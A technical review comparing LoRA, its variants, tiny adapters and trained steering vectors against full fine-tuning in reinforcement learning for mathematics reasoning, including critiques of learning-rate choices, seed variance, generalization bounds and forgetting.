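On the smaller model, the rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's AIME'24 score. The starting checkpoint scored 45.0%, so the adapter achieved about 94% of full fine-tuning's improvement. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the 1.6-point difference between the two methods is about half a problem.

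Still, full fine-tuning does best on both tests and for both model sizes, followed by rank 128 and then rank 64. The adapters may lack capacity. Training used about 128,000 answers, and if each had 1,000 tokens, the teacher gave 128 million scores. The rank-64 adapter for the smaller model has 52 million parameters, which could store roughly 100 million bits at two bits each. Another possible cause is an untuned learning rate, since the paper gives only one rate for its mathematics training.

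### Telling a lack of capacity from poor optimization

Limited capacity and poor optimization affect an adapter differently. In Thinking Machines Lab's SFT experiments on large datasets, low-rank adapters first learned as fast as full fine-tuning and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Large batches, by contrast, hurt adapters of every rank, which points to poor optimization.

When results get worse as rank increases, the cause cannot be a lack of capacity. A rank-128 adapter can represent any rank-64 update if the extra columns of B are zero. If it does worse, training must have failed to find a solution that the adapter could represent.

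### A comparison of twelve adapter methods

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared more than 12 ways of training a small number of weights. They used the reinforcement learning method DAPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 1,024 steps on about 17,400 mathematics problems. The model had already learned to reason from worked examples.

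DoRA, which separates each column of a weight matrix into a length and a direction, gave the best result. It trains the lengths directly and uses a low-rank update for the directions. AdaLoRA, which distributes rank among the matrices during training, also did better than standard LoRA.

| What they trained | Average given in the paper | Mean of the six tests listed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 40.5% | 36.6% |
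| Every weight | 44.9% | 38.8% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| AdaLoRA, rank 32 | 44.2% | 38.1% |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6% | 40.6% |

The paper's averages do not match the scores it lists for the six tests, so the last column gives the plain mean of those scores. By that measure, standard LoRA at rank 32 did not improve the model, and rank 1 made it slightly worse. Full fine-tuning gained only 2.2 points. Three of the six tests have 30 problems each, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

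Yin and colleagues conclude that practitioners should "stop using LoRA for RLVR training", but their experiment does not justify such strong advice. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for every method in the main comparison. If the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning differ by a factor of ten, at least one of them was trained far from its best rate. They tried lower rates for LoRA but no higher ones. Limited capacity is also unlikely to explain the gap at rank 32, since rank 16 did better.

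DoRA's advantage nearly disappeared on a model with seven billion weights, where it scored 55.0% and standard LoRA scored 54.8%. LoRA+, which uses a higher learning rate for B than for A, scored 55.5%. The experiment did not include full fine-tuning at this size. On the smaller model, LoRA scored 43.0% with a batch of 32 and 42.5% with a batch of 128, so this experiment gives no sign that larger batches hurt LoRA much in reinforcement learning.

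### PiSSA and the principal directions

PiSSA uses the same matrices as LoRA but starts them from the principal directions of the pretrained weights. It sets

B₀ = UᵣΣᵣ^½ and A₀ = Σᵣ^½Vᵣᵀ

where Σᵣ contains the r largest singular values of W, and Uᵣ and Vᵣ contain the corresponding output and input directions. The rest of the matrix, W − B₀A₀, stays frozen. The model's behaviour is unchanged at first.

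PiSSA often speeds up SFT, but in Yin and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment its average score fell to 0.2%. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency, described by Zhu and colleagues, to change mostly weights outside the principal directions. MiLoRA's score also fell, to 18.0%, although by this explanation it should have done well because it starts from the smallest singular values. Yin and colleagues suggest that MiLoRA's starting values were so close to zero that training drifted back toward the principal directions.

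Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*. They found that MiLoRA's starting values were not negligible and that its update stayed concentrated in the weakest directions. They identified a second problem, that both methods include the singular values in their starting matrices.

The effect is easiest to see with plain gradient descent. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the first step changes the weights by approximately

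−η(G A₀ᵀA₀ + B₀B₀ᵀ G)

With PiSSA, A₀ᵀA₀ equals VᵣΣᵣVᵣᵀ, so the change along each direction is multiplied by that direction's singular value. Without the singular values, A₀ᵀA₀ would be VᵣVᵣᵀ and the change would not be scaled. Zhang and colleagues prove that PiSSA's first update is larger by a factor of at least σᵣ, the smallest singular value it uses. With Adam, which limits how far A and B move in each step, the factor would be closer to the square root of the singular value. In both cases, PiSSA behaves as if its learning rate were much too high.

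To separate this effect from the choice of directions, Zhang and colleagues tested versions that start in the same directions but without the singular values. Removing the singular values delayed and weakened the collapse when the adapter started in the principal directions, and made training almost as stable as with standard LoRA when it started in the weakest ones. Gradually lowering the learning rate also helped MiLoRA, but PiSSA still collapsed late in training.

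They then designed two variants in which B starts at zero, as in standard LoRA, and the rows of A are singular vectors of W. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests after 500 steps with DAPO at rank 16, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Starting directions | Includes singular values | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | random | no | 62.4% ± 3.0 |
| LoRA-RLPO | principal | no | 65.0% ± 0.6 |
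| LoRA-RLMO | weakest | no | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| PiSSA | principal | yes | 4.6% ± 3.3 |
| MiLoRA | weakest | yes | 51.7% ± 1.0 |

The best average came from the variant that starts in the principal directions, so training there is not harmful in itself, and PiSSA's failure is weak evidence that reinforcement learning must avoid those directions. However, LoRA-RLPO leaves the output side of the update free because B starts at zero.

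Its lead over standard LoRA is uncertain, since the difference of 2.6 points is smaller than the standard deviation of LoRA's runs. The theory does not establish a lead either. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the part that depends on the starting matrix is ‖I − A₀ᵀA₀‖. This is smallest, at 1, when the rows of A₀ are orthonormal. But it also equals 1 whenever no singular value of A₀ exceeds √2, which is almost certain for the usual random start at these sizes, so the bound is the same for standard LoRA.

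### A collapse at high rank

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found that LoRA worked at low ranks and failed abruptly at high ones. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO in a single pass over the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems. All ranks used an α of 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which decreased over the run.

| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
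| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning with the same random seed reached 77.3%, so these results agree with Thinking Machines Lab's at low ranks. (The accuracies appear to come from the training batches at the end of each run, but in a single pass those problems are still new to the model.)

The collapse must be a failure of optimization, because the rank-128 adapter could have represented the successful rank-64 update. High-rank adapters also don't always collapse. Kazakov and Javat note that Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. The lab had tuned the learning rate and used a different schedule. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse.

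The experiments also varied the batch size. One alternative tested, QuanTA, builds its update from several small arrays of numbers, so it can reach a high rank with few trainable weights.

| Method | Batch of 64 (674 steps) | Batch of 128 (337 steps) | Batch of 256 (168 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
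| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 67.6% | 22.5% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 72.2% | 65.8% |

Larger batches made most methods worse, but they also left fewer training steps. This comparison did not include full fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether large batches hurt LoRA more. With batches of 256, the adapters of rank 64 and above stayed near zero throughout, so they never started to learn, rather than learning and then collapsing. When almost every answer is wrong, few groups contain a correct answer to reinforce, so small differences early in training may determine whether a run starts to learn.

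A second seed, run for only some of the ranks, gave similar results. Rank 64 reached 73.8% with batches of 64 but failed with larger ones, and rank 256 failed every time. The 4.7% for rank 128 comes from a single run.

Results for the other methods varied widely between seeds:

| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 64.5% | 73.2% |
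| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 76.6% | 62.5% | 74.4% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 76.2% | 65.2% | 75.1% |

DoRA and QuanTA led with the first seed, but that lead mostly disappears in the averages. With this much variation, the differences between LoRA ranks 1 and 64 also mean little. The study tested DoRA only up to rank 64, where LoRA still worked with the same batch size, so it does not show that DoRA avoids the collapse at high rank.

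Two smaller tests gave opposite results. On the Enigmata logic puzzles, a rank-8 LoRA adapter scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning scored 19.1%, so LoRA may fall further behind outside mathematics. But when Kazakov and Javat tested DeepMath-trained models on 60 recent AIME problems, a rank-16 adapter scored 10.0% and full fine-tuning scored 1.4%. Neither result is firm, because the Enigmata comparison used one seed and results on DeepMath varied between seeds.

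### Multi-step procedures

LoRA also fell short of full fine-tuning at every tested rank in a study of SFT. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle customer conversations according to a flowchart. The models never saw the flowchart, so they had to learn from example conversations when to ask for more information and which branch to take. A second language model played the customer, and a judge model rated from 1 to 5 how well the trained model followed the procedure.

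| Task and model | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 steps in the flowchart, 3B model | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support, 14 steps, 8B model | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps, 8B model | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On the travel task, ranks 16 and 64 scored 2.50 and 2.44. The LoRA models still ended at least 95% of these conversations, but often by skipping decisions or failing to collect required information. A different judge model gave the same ordering, with smaller gaps.

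Dennis and colleagues argue that procedures require high-rank changes. They found that the best rank-128 approximation captures only 43% to 51% of the energy in the updates from full fine-tuning, so LoRA could not copy those updates. But in reinforcement learning, adapters have matched full fine-tuning without copying its updates, so a low-rank solution might exist for procedures too.

Limited storage capacity probably doesn't explain why the adapters follow the procedure less well than full fine-tuning. The rank-16 adapter for travel booking has 13 million parameters, enough to store about 26 million bits at two bits each. If the 1,912 training conversations average 1,000 tokens, they contain only about two million bits. A rank-32 adapter also predicted the text of unseen conversations better than full fine-tuning did, with a loss of 0.81 compared with 0.89, even though it followed the procedure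 less well.

The drop in score at higher ranks on the travel task may come from the training settings. Dennis and colleagues set α to twice the rank, which cancels LoRA's division by the rank. At the same learning rate, the expected first change to the weights is eight times as large at rank 128 as at rank 16. This scaling cannot explain the low score at rank 16, where α has the common value of 32 and the learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning. Low-rank updates may be worse at expressing such procedures, or the adapters may have learned the wording of the examples at the expense of the decisions behind it.

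Reinforcement learning might avoid the second problem, because the model would practise in its own conversations and be rewarded for the outcome. The study did not test this, so the problem is a reason for caution when training adapters for multi-step tasks, not a known limit of reinforcement learning with LoRA.

### Conditions and results

| Condition | Result | Likely cause of any gap | Source |
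|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and GSM8K, learning rate tuned for each rank | Same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning down to rank 1 | No clear gap | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, learning rate tuned | Nearly identical learning curves and similar growth in answer length | No clear gap | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Adapters on attention matrices only | Worse than adapters on the MLP | Optimization | Thinking Machines Lab |
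| Large batches in SFT | Gap grows with batch size at every rank | Optimization | Thinking Machines Lab |
| SmolLM3-3B, rank 1, ten times the learning rate | Matching training reward | No clear gap | Hugging Face |
| Per-token scores from the model itself, rank 128 | 97.8% of full fine-tuning's AIME'24 score | Possibly capacity | Liu and colleagues |
| 1.5B model, one learning rate for all methods | LoRA 42.5%, full fine-tuning 44.9%, DoRA 46.6% | Unclear, learning rate not tuned for each method | Yin and colleagues |
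| PiSSA, which starts from scaled principal directions | 4.6%, compared with 62.4% for standard LoRA | Optimization | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B on hard DeepMath problems, one learning rate for all ranks | 73% to 79% at ranks 1 to 64, 4.7% at rank 128 | Optimization | Kazakov and Javat |
| SFT on a 14-step procedure, ranks 16 to 128 | 2.10 to 2.54 out of 5, compared with 4.11 for full fine-tuning | Unclear, but probably not storage | Dennis and colleagues |

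## How few trained parameters reinforcement learning needs

Even at rank 1, a LoRA adapter for a model with eight billion weights has about three million trainable parameters. Morris and colleagues designed a smaller adapter, TinyLoRA, to find out how few parameters are enough. Training only 13 parameters raised a Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Later experiments suggest that much of this kind of gain comes from modest changes, such as making the model's answers less random.

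### From LoRA to a single number

TinyLoRA builds on LoRA-XS, which takes the r strongest principal directions of each pretrained matrix W, freezes them, and trains only a small r × r matrix R between them:

W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

As in PiSSA, U, Σ and V hold the output directions, singular values and input directions. Each entry of R controls how strongly the update sends one input direction to one output direction. The adapter has r² trainable numbers per matrix, whatever the size of the matrix. Even at r = 1, adapting every attention and MLP matrix in Qwen2.5-7B takes 196 trainable numbers.

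TinyLoRA gets below this limit in two steps. The first is to build R from u fixed random matrices and train only the amounts of each, v₁ to vᵤ:

R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ

Suppose r = 2, u = 1, and the random matrix is

```
P =  0.5  -1.2
     0.3   0.8
```

Training can then only scale this pattern. For example, if v₁ = 0.1, the entries of R are 0.05, −0.12, 0.03 and 0.08.

In the second step, several weight matrices share the same trained numbers. If each group of up to 16 matrices shares one number, the 196 matrices need 13 numbers. If all of them share one, the adapter has only one trained number, and training can only move the model along one fixed, randomly chosen line. Nearly every weight in the adapted matrices still changes.

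The adapter file only has to store the trained parameters, since software can recompute the principal directions from the original model and regenerate the random matrices from a seed. Thirteen parameters in bf16 take up 26 bytes.

In tests on smaller models, r = 2 worked best. For a fixed total number of trained parameters, reducing u to 1 before making more matrices share parameters worked better. A TinyLoRA update with r = 2 lies entirely in the two strongest principal directions of each matrix. Its success adds to the evidence that reinforcement learning can work in those directions, even if full fine-tuning mostly changes weights elsewhere.

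### Results on mathematics problems

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and with SFT, using the best of seven learning rates for each adapter size.

| Trained numbers | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Even a single trained number improved accuracy by about 4 points with GRPO. SFT worked best with at least a million.

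The GRPO run used about 90,000 episodes, but 13 bf16 numbers can hold at most 208 bits, so the improvement needed far less information than the limit of one bit per episode. The comparison with SFT is less conclusive, because SFT used solutions that the model had not written. Morris and colleagues note that the results may differ for SFT on a model's own answers.

The paper also gives the untrained model's GSM8K score as 76% in this experiment but 88.2% in a table of harder tests, which takes its figures for untrained and fully trained models from an earlier study, SimpleRL-Zoo. The 13-number adapter scores 91.8% in that table, a gain of only 3.6 points. Differences in prompts, grading or sampling could explain the gap between the two baselines.

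The table below gives average scores on GSM8K and five harder mathematics tests, after training on 8,523 difficult problems.

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 numbers | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 | About 100,000 or 129,000 | Every weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | not given | 43.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

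On the 7B Instruct model, an adapter with 196 trained parameters achieved 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and one with 13 achieved about two thirds. The 13-parameter adapter raised the MATH-500 score from 64.6 to 74.6, close to the 78.2 from full fine-tuning, but it raised the Minerva Math score only from 25.7 to 27.1, compared with 38.6 from full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning still did clearly better than adapters on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where training 392 parameters gave 70% of the gain from full fine-tuning and training about 100,000 gave 80%. The adapter and full fine-tuning results come from different studies, so some of these gaps may be due to differences in setup.

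Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues expect this trend to continue, so that training a handful of parameters may be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of weights. The largest models in their experiments had about eight billion weights.

### Less random answers

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families. It measured accuracy both with sampling, where the model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, and with greedy decoding, where it always picks the most probable token. The table shows MATH-500 scores for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

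| | Random sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| GRPO, 4 numbers | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| GRPO, 16 numbers | 57.8% | 67.7% |

Greedy decoding raises the untrained model's score by 20.5 points, more than training 16 parameters does under random sampling. With greedy decoding, the same 16 parameters add only 3.7 points. Much of a tiny adapter's gain under random sampling may therefore come from making the model's answers less random. A rank-32 LoRA adapter reached 72.0% under random sampling, well above the untrained model's greedy score, so it must have done more than reduce randomness.

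The Instruct version of this model, which Morris and colleagues used for their main result, had little room to improve in this test. Even rank-32 LoRA raised its sampled MATH-500 score by only 2.9 points. However, Kulkarni and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for each adapter, and they limited answers to 1,024 tokens.

With up to four trained parameters, GRPO improved Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. These models may need more parameters, or they may have received too few rewards to learn from. Before this training, Llama solved 5.4% of the MATH-500 problems under random sampling. At that rate, all four answers in a group would be wrong about 80% of the time, and probably more often in training, because the training problems came from the harder levels of MATH.

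GRPO may also be a poor way to train so few parameters. Kulkarni and colleagues tried Bayesian optimization, which tests one setting of the parameters on 256 problems, fits a statistical model to the scores so far, and uses it to choose the next setting. With four parameters, this improved Qwen2.5-7B's sampled MATH-500 score by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for GRPO, and typically took about 30% as much computation. The advantage disappeared on this model with eight parameters.

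### Training one vector per layer

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to a model's internal state at every token. Researchers usually calculate one by comparing the model's internal states on contrasting texts, such as positive and negative reviews. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used reinforcement learning instead. They froze all the weights and trained one vector s for each layer, so that the layer's output h becomes

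h' = h + s

Training one steering vector per layer in Llama-3.1-8B involves 131,072 trainable numbers, because the model has 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 numbers. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the input, whereas what a LoRA adapter adds depends on the input.

The table shows accuracy on MATH after training on MATH. The last column divides the gain from steering by the gain from full fine-tuning.

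| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | LoRA, rank 4 | Every weight | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% | 92% |

When the researchers trained and tested on GSM8K, the share was 88% to 100%. They tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full fine-tuning may not have reached its best result.

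The near-zero starting scores also inflate these shares. Training rewarded an answer only if it was correct and inside a required box command. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1% on GSM8K in the study, but Kulkarni and colleagues used a different prompt and grader and measured 14.5% with random sampling and 43.9% with greedy decoding. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from learning the expected format, which should be easy for any adapter.

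Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, repeated the comparison on six mathematics tests. Steering vectors raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 14.3% to 42.9%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 43.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering vectors raised the average from 11.7% to 25.8%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 26.4%. Steering vectors therefore achieved about 97% and 96% of the gains from full fine-tuning. But the starting scores are again for random sampling. With greedy decoding, the untrained models scored 24.8% and 21.5%, so changing the decoding method gave the Llama model about two thirds of the gain without any training.

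### What the vectors do inside the model

Sinii and colleagues studied how the vectors work by training one layer's vector at a time. The best single vectors reached about 40% on the Qwen model and 24.7% on the Llama model, close to the results from steering every layer.

A vector at the last layer can only change the probabilities of the next token, because no later layer processes its effect. In the Qwen model, this vector alone provided about half of the gain from full fine-tuning. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt improved the untrained model by 10 to 11 points, roughly three quarters of the vector's gain. In the Llama model, the equivalent word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

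The vector one layer earlier gave the Qwen model a larger gain. It worked mostly through the final layer's MLP and left the attention patterns unchanged. It made words such as "calculations" more likely than "solution", which may discourage the model from ending its answer too early. It also made new lines and the symbols that begin Python comments more likely.

Vectors in the middle layers often worked better still, but researchers understand them less well. The 2025 study compared one model's vectors with the directions that represent individual tokens. A vector in the middle of the model pointed toward words about checking, such as "correctness" and "precision", while one near the end pointed toward connectives such as "because" and "therefore". This evidence is only suggestive, because a language model sorted the words into themes and later layers can change a vector's effect. The experiment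 with "To" is stronger evidence because it changed the model's behaviour and measured the result.

Steering vectors trained on one model also work to some extent in related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave its Instruct version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. The figure was 55% for Qwen2.5-7B, but vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the Instruct model worse.

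### Small adapters with provable accuracy

A very small adapter cannot memorize many training problems, so a high score on those problems is evidence that it will also do well on new ones. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses this idea to derive a generalization bound, which is a minimum accuracy that a model will reach, with a stated probability, on new problems from the same source as its training problems. A bound is vacuous if it is too low to be useful.

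Their bound takes the adapter's accuracy on the training problems and subtracts a penalty for the chance that it did well by luck. The main part of the penalty is

√(C ln 2 / 2m)

where C is the number of bits needed to describe the adapter and m is the number of training problems. C bits can describe at most 2^C adapters, so a small C leaves few chances to find one that fits the training problems by accident. The mathematics adapter took 7,726 bits and had 456,285 training problems, which gives a penalty of 7.7 points. Smaller terms, mostly for measuring accuracy on a sample of those problems, raise the total to about 11. An adapter of one million bits would have a main penalty of 87 points, so its bound would be useless.

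Zhu, Alur and Kang took three steps to get a good adapter this small. They first trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation to train a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it. The TinyLoRA adapter has 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the list.

They did this separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The compressed adapters took 3,426 to 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte each, and kept 84% to 97% of the larger adapter's accuracy. The accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's and 6 to 11 points below the compressed adapter's measured accuracy. Training TinyLoRA directly with reinforcement learning gave guaranteed accuracies 15% lower on average.

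The bounds are more useful as an explanation than as a way to test a model. If developers set aside 4,096 problems for testing, a standard statistical bound guarantees that the measured accuracy is within about two points of the true accuracy, whatever the adapter's size. Neither kind of bound covers problems from a different source.

### Whether reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities

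According to the elicitation view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use abilities it already gained in pretraining. TinyLoRA strongly supports this view for the gains it achieves. Its 26 trained bytes cannot contain a method for solving word problems, so nearly all of the skill must already be in the frozen model. The experiment with the word "To" is even more direct evidence, since it involved no training.

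In their 2025 study, Sinii and colleagues argue instead that if steering matches full fine-tuning, the model must already have had the skill. They assume that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has, but their experiment does not test this. Adding a vector changes what the later layers compute, and might combine existing features in ways the untrained model never would. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

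Equal scores also do not show that full fine-tuning only elicits existing abilities, since it might teach the model new methods that happen to reach the same accuracy. When tiny adapters score lower than full fine-tuning, as on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the remaining gain could come from new skills or from existing ones that need finer control.

Training may also elicit something less impressive than reasoning. Morris and colleagues suggest that training a few parameters may be enough to teach a model to write longer answers, which often improves its mathematics. Scores may also rise because the model answers less randomly or uses the right format. In the work on bounds, for example, the mathematics adapter's guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the untrained model's accuracy. The adapter can't have learned those facts from mathematics problems, but both tasks required answers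 in the same box format.

If Qwen models saw the test problems in pretraining, as some researchers suspect, a tiny adapter may partly be helping the model recall solutions. That would still be elicitation, but the test results would be a poor guide to how the adapter performs on unfamiliar tasks.

Training very few parameters also works for Llama, although the lowest counts may work only for Qwen. Morris and colleagues found that Llama barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trained parameters but reached 85% with about 500. With 100, a 3-billion-weight Llama model scored 60% and a Qwen model of similar size scored 74%. They estimate that Llama needs about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to perform equally well, which is still thousands of times fewer than rank-1 LoRA uses.

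Most of this evidence comes from school and competition mathematics, which pretraining data covers extensively. The work on bounds extends it to programming, general knowledge and database queries, but only for Qwen models and with thousands of trained parameters. A tiny adapter is much less suitable when a task depends on information the model lacks. Thirteen bf16 parameters hold 208 bits, and a random eight-digit code carries about 26.6 bits, so an adapter of that size could store at most seven codes.

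## Which changes in behaviour an adapter captures

An adapter that matches the score of full fine-tuning may still behave differently. Two models that each solve 80% of a set of problems could solve exactly the same ones, or they could fail on entirely different ones, in which case their results would differ on 40% of the set.

An adapter trained with reinforcement learning could match the score of full fine-tuning without learning the same behaviour or having the same side effects outside the training task. There is good evidence that adapters can match the score in mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab also saw answers grow longer and include more backtracking with both adapters and full fine-tuning. This is encouraging evidence of similar behaviour, but it covers only the visible style of the reasoning. Few studies have compared side effects directly, and much of what researchers know about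 them comes from SFT.

### A loss of ability that LoRA avoided

Verma used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B on mathematics, once with every weight trainable and once with LoRA on a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight. The table shows accuracy on AIME competition problems in the model's "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before answering.

| Model | Training | Steps | AIME accuracy |
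|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | none | 0 | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | reinforcement learning, every weight | 200 | 22.2% |
| 14B model | reinforcement learning, LoRA | 100 | 46.7% |
| 14B model | on-policy distillation | 200 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | reinforcement learning, LoRA | 100 | 52.5% |

Full fine-tuning improved the model on the kind of mathematics it practised, but halved its AIME accuracy. Its results in safety, question answering and code also slipped. The 14B LoRA model kept its AIME accuracy. (The 32B result says little about training, because Verma compares it with the smaller model's starting score.)

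Verma attributes the difference to where the two methods change the model. Full fine-tuning changed the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the output layer, which turns numbers back into token probabilities, while the LoRA adapters left both unchanged. LoRA's overall change to the weights, relative to their size, was also about seven times smaller.

This explanation is untested. In the fully fine-tuned model, the embedding and output layers changed less than half as much, in relative terms, as the attention and MLP matrices, so the damage could have come from any of these layers. Restoring the embedding and output layers to their original values and repeating the AIME test would easily check this. LoRA also doesn't inherently protect both layers, since trainers can attach an adapter to the output layer.

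The comparison has other weaknesses. The factor of seven compares a 32B LoRA model at step 100 with a 14B fully fine-tuned model at step 200, so the LoRA model had half as many steps in which to lose anything. Verma repeated each AIME test three or four times, which makes the drop convincing, but the repeats appear to come from a single training run, so they don't show how often full fine-tuning would cause such a loss.

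Verma also looked at which tokens the full fine-tuning affected, using 2,048 tokens of mathematical text. The half of the tokens that the original model was least certain about accounted for 99.8% of the change in its predictions, and the top 5% accounted for about half. This is partly expected, because a small change in the weights barely shifts a probability that is already close to 1. Still, the same checkpoint lost half its AIME accuracy, so changes at a few uncertain points in a solution can evidently do a lot of harm, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on them.

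Such a loss may show up in one test but not another. Verma warns that a checkpoint can look fine with greedy decoding but much worse in thinking mode.

### How far the model moves from its starting point

The KL divergence between the trained model and the original is a more general way to compare behaviour. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) tracked it while training Gemma-3-1B-it, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with adapters of rank 4 to 128. Each run lasted 300 steps.

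The divergence grew steadily with rank in all three models, and was roughly ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy changed much less. Without a KL penalty, the Qwen model scored 76.0% on GSM8K at rank 4 and 77.6% at rank 128, and the Llama model scored 68.2% and 68.0%. Only the Gemma model improved noticeably, from 48.2% to 52.3%. Two adapters can therefore reach nearly the same score with very different divergences.

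To explain the trend, Rottman and colleagues derive an upper limit on the divergence for a network with a single layer:

KL ≤ μe^μ, where μ = √(rk) (‖B₀‖‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖‖ΔB‖)

Here r is the rank, k is the number of inputs, A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting matrices, ΔA and ΔB are the changes during training, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. With everything else fixed, μ grows with the square root of the rank. But μ is a limit, and raising it does not force the model to move further. The analysis assumes that B starts with random numbers, whereas standard LoRA starts it at zero, which removes the first term. Rottman and colleagues present the result as intuition, not as a prediction for real language models.

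They also compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on the Gemma model. The adapter's divergence stayed at about a tenth of that from full fine-tuning, with or without a KL penalty. Removing the penalty left the adapter's final reward unchanged at just below 4, but reduced the reward from full fine-tuning from 3 to zero.

The learning rate may account for much of this. Every run used 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the best rate for LoRA is typically about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so the fully trained model was effectively taking much larger steps. Miahi and Belilovsky saw GRPO with full fine-tuning begin to break down at about that rate. A similar problem could affect the comparison between ranks if α grew with the rank. The study also used only one random seed per setting. It shows that low-rank adapters can stay close to the original model, but it does not establish that low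 rank is the reason.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT

Divergence matters because it helps to predict forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with SFT and with reinforcement learning (GRPO), using dozens of settings. They then compared models that had reached the same score on the new task. Reinforcement learning left results on six unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the difference.

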